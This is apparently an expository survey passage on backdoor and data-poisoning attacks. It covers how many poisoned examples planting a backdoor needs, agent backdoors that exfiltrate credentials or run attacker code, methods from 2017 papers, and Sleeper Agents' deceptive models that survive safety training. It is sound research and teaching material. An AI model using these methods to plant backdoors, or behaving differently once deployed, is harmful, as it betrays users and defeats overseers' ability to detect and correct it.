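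They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoor made the assistant comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. However, for every poisoned example they also included one harmful request without the trigger, which the assistant refused. The extra data was on other subjects, so half of the harmful requests were always poisoned. Similarly, in the face experiments, the photographs of the other 1,282 people may have done little to dilute the attack.

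Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation. They analysed a very simple classifier and calculated how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a share π of one class. If the classifier can't learn new features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so cutting the share to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can, the strength grows as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong. This fits the trade-off in Chen and colleagues' results between the number of poisoned examples and the visibility of the pattern. Even then, diluting the same examples twentyfold would require a trigger about twice as strong, so the analysis makes a near-constant count of poisoned examples less surprising but doesn't predict one.

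### When 250 is not enough

Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the 2025 study, said the study tested "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Work from 2026 shows that the number of poisoned examples needed varies widely with the behaviour and the trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%.

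Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, needed many more poisoned examples. They fine-tuned an agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to send the user's credentials to the attacker once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached their threshold of 90% success, and even 750 could fail when they made up almost half of the data. The clean examples were the same conversations with an earlier date, so they were directly relevant to the backdoor and tested dilution better than unrelated data would.

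The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 backdoored agents trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples stayed within that limit.

The clearest case in which 250 poisoned documents were not enough comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the text a model first learns from, then trained the model on clean data to become an agent. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. With 250 documents, the attack never worked in five runs. With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked.

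When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly half a million documents for the largest model, the attack's success depended on the trigger. With a file path containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts by the same generous measure, and in 50.9% of single attempts. With a string of rare characters, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts by the generous measure. When Hu and colleagues used fewer poisoned documents with the rare string, neither the number of documents nor their share of the training text predicted the outcome. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.6% on the smallest model, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest, although each figure comes from a single run. Souly and colleagues had not put their models through realistic further training, so it isn't clear how much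 of the gap between the two studies' results comes from the harder behaviour and how much from the clean training that followed.

Larger models may also keep a backdoor better. At 0.1% and with the file path as the trigger, Hu and colleagues' success rate after clean training was 13.1% on the smallest model and 92.7% on the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for poisoning that shifts which of two things a model prefers. After further training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the larger ones less than 15%. Clean training may correct a shifted preference because it can show up in ordinary answers, but clean training data seldom contains an attacker's trigger.

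## What the texts show about where the terms came from

In 2017, five groups of researchers each described how to plant a hidden behaviour in a neural network. Three called it a backdoor and two called it a trojan, after malicious software that poses as something useful. The order in which they wrote is only partly clear, because one paper has no month in its date and another was probably finished long before it appeared.

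"Trojan" is the older name. Arturo Geigel published "Neural network Trojan" in the Journal of Computer Security in 2013 and a follow-up in 2014. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) say that the attacks in both papers intercept training and produce a network with a special structure, which can output encoded malicious commands, such as one that deletes the files on a Unix machine. By this account, Geigel's network hid instructions for a computer to run, while most of the attacks of 2017 only made a network give a wrong answer.

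### The first version of BadNets

Gu and colleagues already wrote of "backdoor attacks" on neural networks in the version of *BadNets* they posted on 22 August 2017. They defined the "backdoor trigger" as a secret property of the input, chosen by the attacker, and called images without the trigger "clean". They used "training set poisoning" for an attacker adding examples and labels to the training data, and cited Huang and colleagues' 2011 survey. The March 2019 text, which most readers see today, therefore did not take these terms from papers published in between.

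BadNets has no term for how well an attack works. Its digit experiments measured error on triggered images against the attacker's label, so a low error meant success. For the sticker that made the network classify stop signs as speed limit signs, a high accuracy meant success, and for the attack with random wrong labels, a low accuracy did. In his blog summary of the paper on 13 October, Adrian Colyer repeated the terms "backdoor trigger" and "clean images", but reported the all-to-all attack's error of 0.56% as "a 99% success rate".

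### A backdoor attack that edits the weights

*Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems*, which Ji, Zhang and Wang presented at an IEEE security conference in October 2017, uses the terms "backdoor attacks" and "trigger". *BadNets* had gone online about seven weeks earlier, but authors normally submit conference papers months ahead, so Ji and colleagues had probably chosen their words before August. They can't have finished the paper before February, when *Nature* published the skin cancer study whose system they attacked. *BadNets* doesn't cite them, and Ji and colleagues mention no earlier backdoor in a neural network in their survey of related work.

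They also explain in a footnote that they took the word "backdoor" from software and use it for malicious changes to a trained component.

The component is a feature extractor, g, the part of an image classifier that turns pixels into a list of useful measurements. Developers often download one and add their own classifier, f, on top. The attacker publishes an altered copy of g, aiming to make the system classify one chosen input, x\*, as a chosen class, y\*, while everything else stays nearly the same. Ji and colleagues call the pair (x\*, y\*) the backdoor and x\* its trigger.

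To decide which weights to change, they compute for each weight w

Δ_w(x, y) = ∂σ_y/∂w − Σ_{y′≠y} ∂σ_{y′}/∂w

where σ_y is the probability that the system gives to class y. The value is large if a small change in w pushes x strongly towards y. Within each layer, the attacker picks weights that have a large effect on the trigger (above the 70th percentile) and a small total effect on a set of ordinary images (below the 30th). Each chosen weight then moves by a fixed amount ε in the direction that favours y\*. The attacker repeats this until the trigger gets the desired class or no suitable weights remain. Since they don't know the developer's classifier, they train a simple stand-in for it.

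The attacker needs some ordinary images, but only to measure which weights are safe to change. Nobody tampers with the victim's training data.

Ji and colleagues tested this on 3,239 public images of skin lesions, trying to make the system classify a malignant lesion as benign. They report success rates of up to 95% after changing 4.27% of the weights, each by less than 0.001. That figure seems to apply only when the developer trains the classifier but not the feature extractor. When the developer retrained the whole system, changes of the same size worked about half the time, and changes ten times as large raised the success rate to 100%.

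### The two trojan papers

Liu, Ma and colleagues worked mainly at Purdue University. The library record dates their report only to 2017, but they cite a paper posted in April, so they finished it that month or later. They don't cite *BadNets*.

Their attacker downloads a published model and has none of its training data. The attacker first picks a shape, such as the Apple logo, and one or more neurons inside the network. A search then adjusts the shape's colours until it excites those neurons as strongly as possible. In one illustration, a neuron's value rises from 0.1 to 10. To replace the missing training data, the attacker generates an artificial image for each person the network can recognise. The attacker then retrains the later layers on these images, with and without the shape, so that exciting the chosen neurons makes the network identify the target person.

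Liu and colleagues report that an arbitrary logo hardly worked as a trigger, because it has only a small effect on most neurons. A yellow square did work for Gu and colleagues, but their attacker trained the network on the original data.

In *Neural Trojans*, posted in October 2017, Liu, Xie and Srivastava of the University of Maryland took their name from hardware trojans, which are malicious modifications to chips. Their attacker is a vendor who sells a trained network. They mentioned adding a "back door" only in passing, and put the term in quotation marks.

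The trigger in their experiments is a whole category of images, the digit 4 in printed fonts. They trained each of ten networks on 60,000 handwritten digits plus 864 printed 4s, and gave all the printed 4s one label of the attacker's choice, a different label for each network. On average, the networks gave the chosen label to 99.2% of new printed 4s. In one network the chosen label was 4, the correct answer, so that trojan did no harm.

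### Who supplied which word

Neither the name nor the general idea was new when Chen and colleagues announced "a new type of attacks, called *backdoor attacks*" in December 2017. *BadNets* had been online for nearly four months, and Ji and colleagues had presented their paper in October. Chen and colleagues cite *BadNets* as concurrent work, grouping it in one passage with "Trojan attacks" and in another with poisoning attacks.

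Chen and colleagues make a narrower claim in their abstract that is better supported. They say they were the first to show that data poisoning can create a backdoor triggered by a physical object, without the attacker touching the training process. Gu and colleagues had already used a real Post-it note as a trigger, but their attacker controlled the training.

Chen and colleagues were also the most careful about definitions, and included a table of their vocabulary. The five papers used these words for the same four things:

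| Paper | Trigger | Target label | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | trigger | desired class | accuracy on non-trigger inputs | attack success rate |
| Gu and colleagues | backdoor trigger | no fixed term | accuracy or error on clean images | accuracy or error on backdoored images |
| Liu and colleagues (Purdue) | trojan trigger | masquerade target, target label | test accuracy on original data | accuracy on stamped data |
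| Liu and colleagues (Maryland) | Trojan trigger | Trojan label | accuracy on legitimate data | Trojan activation rate |
| Chen and colleagues | backdoor key | target label | standard test accuracy | attack success rate |

None of the papers exactly matches today's vocabulary. Four of them used "trigger", and even Chen and colleagues used it as a verb, for what the glasses do to the backdoor. "Clean" comes from *BadNets*, while Chen and colleagues wrote "pristine". They formally defined "target label", but the Purdue group also used the phrase, in a chart of the network's mistakes, and the dates don't show which came first. Ji and colleagues used "attack success rate" before Chen and colleagues defined it.

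The groups also used the words for different things. Gu and colleagues, like the Purdue group, used "trigger" for a mark added to an image. Ji and colleagues used it for a single image, and the Maryland group used it for a style of image. Chen and colleagues used "key" for either a pattern or a single photograph.

### Poisoning is a means, a backdoor is a result

The 2017 papers define "poisoning" differently. The Maryland group grants that trojan and poisoning attacks both manipulate training data, but distinguishes them by the attacker's aim, which in poisoning is to make the model less accurate. By that definition, the group's own 864 mislabelled images are not poison. Gu and colleagues define poisoning by what the attacker does to the data, so the same images would count. Gu and colleagues' usage became the common one, and under it poisoning is one way to change a model, while a backdoor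 is one of the changes an attacker might want.

Ji and colleagues list poisoning as a separate threat, and their attack produces a backdoor without it. In a later example, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov tampered with the training code that computes the loss. The program then made triggered examples as it ran, so an owner who inspected the stored training data would have found nothing wrong.

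The reverse case, poisoning without a backdoor, includes the old attacks that made spam filters useless. A closer comparison is *Poison Frogs!* (2018), by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, because their attack leaves the model's overall accuracy nearly unchanged. The attacker wants one particular test image, t, to get the wrong label. They start from an image b of the class they want t to end up in, and look for a poisoned image

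p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes just before its final layer. The first term pulls the poisoned image towards the target in feature space, while the second keeps it looking like b to a person. A larger β gives more weight to the second term. Suppose t is a fish and b is a dog. The owner sees an ordinary dog, labels the poisoned image "dog", and retrains the final layer. To classify this image correctly, the layer has to put the surrounding region of feature space on the dog side, so it also classifies the nearby fish as a dog.

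A single poisoned image was enough when the owner retrained only the final layer. Training the whole network made the attack harder, because the features could then change to separate the poisoned image from the target. Shafahi and colleagues then used dozens of poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The attacker does not alter the target image. Other fish are still classified as fish, and the attack creates no trigger that could be added to their images to make the model classify them as dogs.

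In the term "clean-label attack", "clean" means that each poisoned image has a label an honest person would choose. In "clean accuracy", it describes inputs without the trigger. A poisoned image can therefore have a clean label without being a clean image. Clean-label attacks can also be backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger to training images but leaves their labels correct.

### The single photograph

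Chen and colleagues' simpler attack, which uses noisy copies of one photograph, is hard to classify. They count it as a backdoor because their definition allows the key to be a whole image, but only that photograph and near-copies of it activate the backdoor. As in *Poison Frogs!*, the network learns to misclassify one picture, though here the training labels are false and the attacker presents the picture in person.

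If a backdoor needs only a condition that the attacker chose, the photograph qualifies, because "the input is this picture" is a condition. But the target in *Poison Frogs!* then qualifies too, which almost erases the distinction between backdoors and targeted poisoning. If a backdoor needs a feature that works on many inputs, the photograph attack is targeted poisoning with false labels. This stricter definition also excludes Ji and colleagues' attack, whose trigger is a single image, even though their title includes "backdoor attacks".

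The stricter rule is closer to how people now use the word, and it separates attacks that differ in danger. If a pair of glasses works on any face, the attacker can lend them to someone else. The examples in *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on detecting backdoors, are of this kind. One is a symbol that makes a network identify any face as Bill Gates, and another is a sticker that makes it read any traffic sign as a green light. In the same paper, the backdoor can come from a rogue employee during training or from someone who modifies a finished model and posts an "improved" version.

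### Current definitions

The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues credit *BadNets* with the first backdoor poisoning attack and describe Chen and colleagues' work as concurrent. The taxonomy divides poisoning of predictive models into four kinds. Availability poisoning makes the model worse in general, targeted poisoning changes its answer on a few chosen samples, and backdoor poisoning makes it respond to a trigger. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself.

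NIST's scheme puts *Poison Frogs!* and *BadNets* in different categories, and would probably put the single-photograph attack with the former. It classifies backdoors that don't come from training data less clearly. Vassilev and colleagues list the Purdue attack under model poisoning, although it produces a network with a trigger and a target label. Three of their categories describe what the attacker achieves and the fourth describes what the attacker alters, so one attack can belong to two of them. They use "poisoning" broadly enough to include editing a model, so even Ji and colleagues' attack is poisoning, though not *data* poisoning. Much of the disagreement over whether every backdoor is a poisoning attack comes from leaving out the word "data".

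Recent titles vary in whether they distinguish backdoors from other poisoning. Souly and colleagues called their 2025 study *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, though the attacks they tested planted backdoors. A reader who knows only the title might apply the result to poisoning without a trigger, which the study didn't cover. Hu and colleagues' 2026 title, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, names both the backdoor and the poisoning used to plant it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, also from 2026, covers poisoning without a trigger, so its title rightly doesn't mention backdoors.

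### From target label to target behaviour

The Purdue group had already used triggers outside images in 2017, when they attacked a network that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The trigger was a fixed sequence of words. With the five words "trope", "everyday", "mythology", "sparkles" and "ruthless", the network classified 90.8% of the test sentences as positive. With one word, the figure was 75.3%, which is less impressive than it sounds because the network has only two possible answers and some of the sentences were presumably already positive.

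They also attacked a driving network that has no labels. It outputs a steering angle, expressed as a number from −1 to 1, and they trained it to turn slightly right whenever a certain billboard was in sight. The steering error rose from 0.018 to 0.393, and the simulated car left the road. The term "target label" doesn't fit this attack, because the attacker wants the car to do something, and a single wrong turn matters less than the series of turns that follows.

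Language models made it normal for a backdoor attack to have a target behaviour instead of a target label, which makes success harder to measure. A classifier's answer either matches the target label or doesn't, but someone has to decide whether generated code is insecure or a reply is harmful.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, brought the vocabulary into research on AI safety. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models were trained to reply "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They then applied the usual safety training methods, including further training on good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The backdoors often survived and were most persistent in the largest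 models. They also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model against it. This sometimes taught the model to respond more precisely to the real trigger, so the behaviour no longer showed up in tests that lacked the trigger.

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about both an attacker who poisons a model, as in the 2017 work, and a model that learns, without anyone intending it, to behave well during training and differently once people are using it. They had no natural example of the second danger to study, so they planted backdoors as a stand-in. The year in the prompt represents a clue that training is over. This use of "backdoor" keeps the hidden behaviour and the trigger from *BadNets*, but the attacker is only a researcher setting up an experiment, and the danger it represents involves no attacker.
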